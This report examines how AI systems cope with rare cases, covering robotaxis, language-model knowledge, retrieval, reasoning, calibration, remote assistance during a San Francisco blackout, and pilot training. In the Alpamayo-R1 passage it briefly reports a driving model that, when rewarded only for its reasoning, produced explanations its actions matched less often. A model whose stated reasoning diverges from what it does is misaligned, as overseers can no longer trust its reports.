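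The two sides disagree partly because Koopman counts situations while Mobileye counts kinds of failure. One kind, such as "partly hidden pedestrian", can cover endless situations. Mobileye's claim is also narrower than it first appears, because the company accepts that driving has "effectively infinite variation", and Meteor excludes "black swans", meaning combinations so unusual that they will practically never recur. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, so a failure that Meteor cannot name would be missing from the list by definition.

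Whether simulation can prepare a system for new events depends largely on how many features have to coincide to cause a failure. Suppose 50 features of a scene could matter. They form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. A company could work through the list if most failures depend on one or two features, but not if they often depend on four, unless fixing the failure for one group also fixed it for many others.

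A company could test this by freezing its list of scenarios, driving millions of new miles in unfamiliar cities and asking independent reviewers to identify which serious failures were missing from the list. This applies the Good–Turing idea to failures. If only 2 of 100 failures were missing, and the share kept falling as the list grew, the result would support Mobileye's view. If about 40 of 100 were still missing after the company had doubled its list several times, it would support Koopman's.

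The reviewers would need a strict rule for which failures count as listed, because a label such as "unusual object" fits almost anything. They could count a failure as covered only if training on other examples of the named scenario corrects it on real footage the company has kept out of training. They should also report the most harmful failures separately, since a list could cover 98% of failures and still miss the deadliest.

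Neither side gives such a count. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the service expands to 15 cities. This fits Koopman's view, but some of those situations may be new versions of known problems.

Koopman adds that safety has only ever required catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. Identifying a problem is also not enough to solve it, as Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses and closed freeway lanes shows.

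## Can retrieval or reasoning replace having seen a case before?

Even after practice in simulation, a system will sometimes face a new case. It can then look the case up (retrieval) or work out a response step by step from what it already knows (reasoning). Retrieval works well for rare facts that somebody has written down. Systems have used reasoning to answer previously unsolved mathematical questions, but its measured benefit in driving is much smaller so far.

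### How many documents does it take to learn a fact?

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared what language models knew with how often each fact appeared in their training text. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They covered two standard sets of factual questions and searched 2.1 terabytes of text. The count is rough. In a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

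BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents covered the relevant fact and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose roughly 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents, the same kind of log-linear trend that Udandarao and colleagues later found for pictures.

People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having more relevant documents in the training text caused models to do better on common facts. They took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the training text) and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate than one trained on the full text on questions that had originally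 had many relevant documents. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the model trained on the full text had also got most of those wrong.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extending the trend for facts that appear in fewer than 100 training documents, the team estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, about six million times as many as the largest one had. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 instead, and the estimates varied with the models and questions used.

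That projection assumed developers would keep training models as they had trained BLOOM. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts taken from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. But when they asked about each fact in four differently worded questions, the models failed on 25–33% of the facts. Little-known facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than well-known ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

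Earlier models may therefore have stored some of the facts they seemed to lack, but been unable to recall them. The result is weaker evidence about facts outside Wikipedia, because developers probably favour Wikipedia when they choose training text.

### When does looking it up help?

Kandpal and colleagues gave another family of models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts. In a more realistic test, the keyword search BM25 chose three paragraphs for each question. The models still did better than they had from memory, however common or rare the fact was, and they no longer did badly on rare facts.

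Retrieval can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, asked GPT-3.5 where George H. W. Bush had studied, and it correctly answered Yale. When a search supplied a passage about the Bush presidential library, on the Texas A&M University campus, the model answered Texas A&M. When asked about the much less famous novelist Ellen Litman, it answered Stanford from memory, but correctly answered the University of Pittsburgh when given a passage about her.

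Across 14,837 questions, retrieval helped most when the combination of the person or thing and the relation being asked about was rare in Wikipedia. A combination can be rare even when the person is famous, as with a celebrity's obscure hobby. Large models were often more accurate from memory when the combination was common. Choosing between memory and retrieval based on these frequencies improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

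The search itself can fail on rare names. Many newer search systems compare questions and passages by converting both into lists of numbers, which works well for famous subjects and poorly for obscure ones. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a system on generated questions about little-known subjects, keeping only questions that a second model could reconstruct from the numbers, on the theory that these are easier to learn from. For the rarest subjects in one test, the answer appeared in the system's first ten passages 74.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for BM25, a keyword search method, and 55.0% for the best of the other number-based systems. On famous subjects, that other number-based system still did better, by 89.9% to 81.3%.

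So even the improved search would fail to give the language model the answer to a quarter of the rare questions. The true share may be higher, because a passage counted as a success if it contained the answer's words, whether or not it answered the question.

All these tests used facts found in Wikipedia and questions that name their subject. Retrieval works outside such tests only if someone has written the case down and the system searches for the right thing. Suppose a useful description exists for 90% of rare cases, the search finds it 75% of the time, and the system applies it correctly 90% of the time. The system would handle about 61% of the cases.

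Medicine comes closer to meeting these conditions than driving does. DeepRare can search for a rare disease because a doctor has already recorded the patient's signs. If a car's software mistakes deep floodwater for a wet road, nothing prompts it to look up floods, and there may be less than a second to do so. Developers have more time to search before release. Mobileye's agent, for example, searches recorded driving for scenes like one the software got wrong.

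### Building an answer from familiar parts

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. This lets it handle an unfamiliar case by applying familiar rules one at a time. Suppose a model knows 50 rules, and each case requires four of them in a particular order, with repeats allowed. There are then 50^4, or 6.25 million, possible cases. A learner that memorises whole cases needs an example of every one, while a model that can chain rules needs to learn only the 50 rules.

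A model could reason that the person holding a stop sign on a pole is probably a road worker, because the person wears a high-visibility vest and stands among traffic cones. It could then infer that the car should wait until the sign turns, because road workers use such signs to control traffic. The model must still have learned that road workers direct traffic, but it could have learned this from text instead of driving data.

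A longer chain of reasoning has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a four-step chain is entirely correct about 96% of the time and a 50-step chain only about 60%. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes can do better.

Working in steps can also help a model recall facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were largest on little-known facts and on questions that reversed the usual order of a fact. Models would still be unable to recall roughly 9–20% of all the facts.

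### Do reasoning models still do worse on improbable tasks?

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained specifically to reason. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on puzzles with fixed rules, where it should not matter how common the answer is. One puzzle was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 decoded the message correctly 92% of the time when it was a likely piece of English, but only 47% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4, which was not trained to reason in this way, had scored 51% and 13% in an earlier, similar test, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

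o1 did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The gap between common and rare versions reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", for instance, o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also tended to write more intermediate text for improbable answers and for some of the rare tasks, so these could take longer even when reasoning closed the gap in accuracy.

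Later reasoning models have shown similar weaknesses. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 had to encode a short text with a shift cipher. The model worked out the letters correctly but miswrote the resulting nonsense string in all five attempts. The test used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A larger test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in familiar and obscure programming languages. One of the obscure languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any obscure language. The models had full documentation for each language, and in some tests they could run their programs and correct them up to five times.

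The code-sharing site GitHub lists about 340 times as many projects for Python as for Brainfuck, and more than 60,000 times as many as for Shakespeare. But rarity is only part of the explanation, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Whitespace has more GitHub projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problems in Whitespace, while the 11.2% came from Befunge-98. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since. An agent with more tools might make the task familiar by writing a Python program that translates its solution into the obscure language.

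### What reasoning adds to driving

Several companies now want to put this kind of reasoning into cars. Writing for the driverless-car company Motional, Kannan (2026) argues in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that nobody can write a procedure for every edge case, so a driving model must be able to reason through situations it has never encountered. Tests so far give clearer support for training models on reasoning than for having them reason while driving.

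The rare scenes that Xu and colleagues found in Waymo's logs became a public test with 4,021 segments. For the moment in a scene when the car has to make a decision, human raters gave three possible five-second paths a score out of 10. They took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A driving model that stays close enough to one of these paths receives that path's rating. If it goes beyond the allowed distance,

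score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the model's distance from the path divided by the allowed distance. A model that is 30% over the limit on a path rated 10 therefore gets about 5. The lowest possible score is 4.

| Model | Writes out reasoning first | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
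| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

The best model reasons, but the other two reasoning models do no better as a group than the models that don't reason. Poutine's developers also rewarded it in training for scoring well on this measure, while AutoVLA's developers rewarded it for staying close to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues consider this difference the main reason such training helped Poutine more.

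NVIDIA ran a closer comparison in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), fine-tuning one version of a driving model on paths alone and another on paths plus short explanations, such as "yield because other vehicles reached the intersection first". The second version wrote an explanation before it planned each path. On difficult scenes, this reduced the average distance between the recorded path and the best of six planned ones from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, or by about 12%. On more ordinary scenes, the reduction was about 5%.

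The safety results are less clear. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 17% of cases without reasoning and 11% with it, a difference of four or five scenes. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene and well within the margin of error.

Better explanations do not guarantee better driving, either. When the team rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasoning, its explanations improved from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, as graded by another AI model. But its planned paths became slightly less accurate and matched the explanations less often. Adding a reward for actions that matched the explanation corrected both problems. NVIDIA's later model, Alpamayo 1.5, also received this kind of training, according to *VLADriveBench* (2026).

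NVIDIA's comparison doesn't show whether the car benefited from training on explanations or from writing them as it drove. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. It used 20,000 clips from Motional's cars, each showing a rare event that should change what the car does. The clips came with written explanations of where things were, why the driver acted as they did and what might have happened otherwise.

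Training on all these explanations raised a model's planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, although the model wrote no explanations while planning. The share of planned paths that stayed on drivable ground rose from about 92% to 96%. In another test, a version that wrote out its reasoning first scored 70.23 and took 1,712 milliseconds, while a comparable version that went straight to the path scored 70.91 and took 202 milliseconds. At 40 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in the longer time and less than 4 in the shorter.

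Alpamayo-R1 is much faster because its reasoning is limited to about 40 tokens. It takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for reasoning, while the version without reasoning takes 29. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise attributes 78.5% of the model's running time to generating text. A car has time for an explanation of one or two sentences, but at the same speed per token, a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would take almost two seconds.

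Reasoning did not remove the need for relevant examples. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, their best model's planning score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, though having less data overall may explain part of the drop. General reasoning ability was also not enough by itself. Without training on these clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 38.3% of multiple-choice questions about the risks of alternative actions, while a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters got 83.3%. Some of that gap may exist because only the fine-tuned model could learn the annotators' rules for what counts as unsafe.

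The planning test compares a path with a recording, and its main formula gives half the weight to how closely the path resembles the human driver's. Other road users do not react to the car, so the results do not show how it would recover from a mistake.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The best evidence that reasoning can go beyond training data comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In December, Anthropic posted a short paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has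 an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the result.

These successes are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. No training set contained these solutions, because nobody had found them. The models had learned the definitions and many of the techniques, but they had to combine these in new ways and sometimes invent new techniques. The log-linear trend is therefore not a general limit on what AI can do with unfamiliar problems.

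Part of the success depends on being able to try again. If each attempt at a proof has a chance s of being right, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If each attempt at a proof has an s = 0.1% chance of being correct, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one correct proof. A proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, can then pick it out. The failed attempts waste only computing time. A car that approaches a fallen rider gets one attempt, and no program can certify beforehand that its plan is safe. The car can simulate several plans first, but the simulation may be wrong about what the rider will do.

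A mathematical problem also states everything needed to solve it, whereas a driver may be unable to see whether a child is standing behind a parked van. Reasoning cannot tell the driver whether the child is there, but it can lead to a sensible precaution, such as slowing down. Likewise, a model faced with the lookalike diseases that DeepRare confused can suggest a further test but cannot deduce its result.

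Time is the other large difference. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that an AI system found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Alpamayo-R1 plans a path in less than a millionth of that time. Many patients with a rare disease have waited years for a diagnosis, so a model could spend hours on their records, and a genetic test can sometimes confirm its answer. A model would have far less time to help a patient in cardiac arrest, who needs treatment within minutes.

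Developers can get around the shortage of time by having a slower model reason before the car is on the road. For *nuReasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained each decision after seeing what the driver did next, and human experts checked the explanations. The experts agreed with about 85% of its accounts of the decisions and 76% of its judgements about alternative actions, and they corrected or discarded the rest. This check is less certain than a formal proof and covers only scenes the fleet has already recorded.

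## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help?

A system that can't handle a rare case may still be safe if it recognises this and declines to answer or hands the case to a person. Researchers call this abstention. It fails if the system doesn't recognise such a case, or if nobody can respond to its request for help in time, as happened with Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco.

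### Confidence and unfamiliar input

The simplest warning sign is low confidence from the model itself. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. A developer can then send every case where the model's confidence is below some threshold, such as 90%, to a person.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on rare cases. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers with 95% confidence and 9,500 are right, which is perfect calibration. Those correct answers could include 9,460 of 9,900 common cases but only 40 of 100 rare ones. A system that asks for help only when its confidence is below 90% would not ask in any of the 60 rare cases it gets wrong. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases.

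Developers can also measure how far a new input lies from the training data. An out-of-distribution detector typically compares the model's internal representation of the input with those of its training examples, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. As with tests for a rare disease, most alarms will be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare enough. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs. The detector may also miss a new combination of familiar parts, such as a worker holding a stop sign.

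### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right answer. For a 90% guarantee:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Each case gets a score for how poorly the model did, such as one minus the probability it gave the right label.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
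4. For a new case, the system lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If new cases come from the same conditions as the set-aside ones, the list will include the right label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. A poor model produces longer lists, and a long list is a sign that a person should look at the case.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patients have a common disease and 10 have a rare one. If the list includes the right disease for 900 of the patients with the common disease but for none with the rare one, it is still right for 90% of patients.

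A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each class, but *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports that such thresholds are unreliable for classes with few examples and often make the lists too long. For a disease with eight examples, step 3 sets the threshold at the ninth score. There is no ninth score, so the system has to include that disease in every list. Avoiding this with a 99% guarantee takes at least 99 examples of each class.

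In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used pictures of 1,081 kinds of plant and 8,142 species of plants and animals. Existing methods gave either short lists of possible species that often left out rare ones, or extremely long lists that included them. The paper offers compromises between the two. One method adjusts the scores for how common each species is, and another sets each species' threshold between the overall threshold and the one calculated for that species alone. Both let developers choose how much longer to make the lists to cover rare species better.

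They also used a more revealing measure called macro-coverage, which averages the success rates of the individual classes. In the example with two diseases, it is only 45%. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proves that a weighted version of conformal prediction can guarantee a chosen level of macro-coverage. This is still an average, so a system with 90% macro-coverage over 100 classes could miss ten of them every time. But the method lets developers give more weight to some groups of classes, which could include the most dangerous ones.

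### How often do language models guess?

Language models can say that they don't know, but they differ widely in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions in fields such as health, law and engineering, and calculates

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much higher rate, 51% at maximum effort, but models can improve quickly on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's rate was down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

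A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, so accuracy matters too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would then give about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones, which is a bad trade wherever a wrong answer does much harm. The questions are factual, so the test doesn't show whether a model would notice that a patient's illness was unusual.

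### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who advise a car from a distance when it asks for help. Koopman doubts that robotaxis could operate widely without them, and gives four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

1. **The car recognises when it needs help.** Otherwise it will act in situations for which it has no training.
2. **The assistant understands the scene.** A live view may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
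3. **The assistant has the time and authority to solve the problem.** Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. **The assistant's mistakes are rare enough.** This takes training and monitoring, because the car often has no way to correct them.

Letters collected by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) show that companies give their remote assistants different powers. Tesla's assistants can drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo's assistants answer questions and suggest paths but do not drive. Waymo says that they usually respond within seconds, and that the car resolves most of its questions before an answer arrives and can reject bad advice. In one case, a Waymo car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

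A car can reject a remote operator's bad advice only if its own software detects the mistake. In the January school-bus incident described by the NTSB, the car had requested help because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

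All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often assistants help their cars. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took an assistant 30 seconds, they could answer at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car, which may be enough on an ordinary day.

### The San Francisco blackout

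On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the main outage began at 1:09 pm. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. This arrangement worked for several hours, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

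At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune (2025)). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during which they could not proceed without help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates how often cars were stuck at unlit traffic signals.

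*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on emergency services. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo to have the car moved was left on hold. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

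Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already on the road.

Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software (Fortune). That is largely right, since the cars could cross dark intersections and were following their instructions when they waited. But Waymo had designed those instructions when its fleet was much smaller and had not adapted them to a large blackout.

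Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way for its staff to mark a whole area as blacked out. Cars in that area are then told about the outage and ask for confirmation less often, so one staff decision replaces many nearly identical answers. However, cars also cross more dark intersections without confirmation from a person. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they can usually do so safely, although a person had confirmed some of them.

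The change does not help with other emergencies that affect several cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The November floods also left several cars stuck (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Why a normal reserve of helpers is too small

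An invented example shows how quickly a shared emergency can overwhelm remote assistants. The average number needed is

assistants = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60.

If 1,000 cars each make one two-minute request an hour, the company needs about 33 assistants. If each car makes 30 an hour, it needs 1,000, or one per car.

On an ordinary day, a small reserve of assistants is enough. When cars ask for help independently, the number of requests in progress averages 33, with a standard deviation of about √33, or 6. With 50 assistants on duty, a car would have to wait less than 1% of the time. But in a blackout, all 1,000 cars would have the same reason to ask at once. The 50 assistants could give only 1,500 answers an hour, so each car would get one about every 40 minutes.

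Sharing assistants between cities helps only up to a point. Even if 70 of them had worked only on the 829 cars in San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answer matters. Helping a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the car at the front has moved. Smith also warns that a power cut could disable wireless networks, and then no number of assistants would be enough.

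Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them in joint exercises with city agencies. These exercises could reveal shared failures before a real disaster does. Relying on extra staff alone would be expensive, and there might still be too few of them.

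### When stopping is unsafe

A driverless car that gets no help is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over. Markey's report points out that this assumes the car can get to the side of the road without guidance. Smith writes that a car arguably should not count as fully able to drive itself within its service area if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane when a human driver would not.

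Whether a car should wait for help depends on how long the wait will be. As with an evacuation, waiting is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected cost of the error an assistant would prevent. Suppose that crossing a dark intersection carefully has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 crash, an expected cost of $5. Waiting five seconds for confirmation costs a few cents, so the car should ask. If the wait grows to 40 minutes and the car holds up 100 people for ten minutes each, the delay costs about $330 at $20 an hour, and the car should cross. A fixed confidence threshold would lead to the same decision in both cases. Software could instead take the length of the queue for help into account, and pull over before the intersection if it was not confident enough to cross.

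After an earthquake, a stopped car could block an evacuation route or a fire engine. San Francisco's transport agency therefore wants companies to plan how to move their cars out of the way quickly.

Some medical emergencies also leave no time to wait for a specialist. During a cardiac arrest, the doctor or nurse present has to act at once, even if they have rarely treated one.

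## How are human professionals prepared for rare emergencies?

A pilot, surgeon or midwife may go years without facing a particular emergency and then have only seconds or minutes to deal with it. Airlines and hospitals prepare their staff with simulator drills, written procedures and refresher courses. These methods work well when the real event resembles the drill, but experienced professionals can still fail when a familiar emergency takes them by surprise. People also tend to overlook things they rarely see.

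### Simulator training after two crashes

Airline pilots regularly return to the simulator to practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage in a real aircraft, such as an engine failure at take-off. Regulations allow these sessions to follow standard scenarios, so pilots often know what will go wrong and when.

Two crashes in 2009 showed the limits of this training. Both involved a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot must lower the nose to recover. When Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled near Buffalo, New York, the crew pulled the controls back and overrode the automatic safety system, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*. Less than four months later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot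 at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

Pilots had practised stalls before these crashes, but under different conditions. *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* reports that instructors often stressed holding altitude, although a pilot usually has to lose altitude to recover. Drills also typically took place 5,000 to 10,000 feet above the ground, while recent stall accidents had happened at high altitude or on the approach to landing.

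Regulators in the United States and Europe responded with training in preventing and recovering from upsets. By a definition that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has circulated, an aircraft is in an upset if its nose is more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, if it banks more than 45 degrees, or if its speed is wrong for the conditions. For a stall, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends these steps:

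1. Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle.
2. Push the nose down until the stall warnings stop.
3. Level the wings.
4. Apply thrust as needed.
5. Retract the speed brakes.
6. Return to the intended flight path.

Practising full stalls also required better simulators. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* compared three ways to simulate how a Boeing 737 behaves in a stall. One matched flight-test data, while another combined calculations, wind-tunnel data and the opinion of a test pilot who had stalled the real aircraft. Real data on full stalls are scarce, and driving simulators have the same problem with rare events.

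In evidence-based training, an airline uses data from accidents, incidents and ordinary flights to decide what its pilots need to practise, rather than repeating a fixed list of manoeuvres. ICAO's 2013 manual on the method recommends varying the type of event and when it happens.

### When a familiar emergency comes as a surprise

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well standard drills prepare pilots. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, and all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented just as they had practised them. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented differently from the usual drill. The emergencies were a stall, a sudden change of wind and an engine failure on take-off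 (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, 2023). Geven explains that drills let pilots practise the response but not how to recognise the emergency.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the effect of surprise more closely. They reviewed the FAA's stall procedure with 20 airline pilots and then gave each pilot the same stall twice. Before one stall, they told the pilot it was coming. For the other, they said the next part of the experiment was about disorientation, and asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle just as the stall began.

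| Measure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who lowered the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average time to respond | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average loss of altitude | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

The pilots had practised the recovery earlier in the same session, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. Part of the delay came from looking away from the instruments, though pilots also get distracted in real flights. Surprise made the pilots' technique worse in the simulator, but they all recovered without a dangerous loss of height in both conditions.

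Diarra and colleagues distinguish surprise from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they see, while startle is a reflex set off by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Startle can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. In *Startle Effect Management* (2018), written for the European regulator EASA, Field, Boland and colleagues developed a simple technique that crews can use after surprise or startle.

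### Practising with variation

Twenty other airline pilots took part in a simulator experiment in the Netherlands that tested whether varied practice helps. They flew a light twin-engine aircraft that most of them barely knew, and practised handling engine and rudder failures. Each pilot made 14 short flights, about half an hour in all. Ten pilots knew in advance which failure would occur and repeated the same version several times. For the other ten, the instructors mixed the failures and varied their timing and side, as well as the wind. At first, the instructors told these pilots only that something would go wrong.

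All the pilots then flew from a new airport. During the flight, one engine slowly lost power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify failures during training, so an instructor who judged the methods by progress in training could easily have chosen the worse one.

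The benefit did not extend to a separate test in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings. Neither group had practised for this, and the two did about equally well. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, rather than a general skill at handling surprises. Similarly, extra rare events helped NVIDIA's driving model only when they resembled those in the test. The Dutch experiment was small, and it tested pilots soon after they practised, so it does not show how long the advantage would last.

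### Crisis checklists

Hospitals also use written procedures so staff do not have to remember every step under stress. In a trial at three institutions, 17 operating-room teams managed 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a random half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps from memory and 6% with the checklists, and every team did better with them. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites this result and two other simulation studies. In one, checklists raised the number of key steps completed in intensive care from 7 to 9. In the other, a written aid cut the share of critical steps missed on a surgical ward from 33% to 10%.

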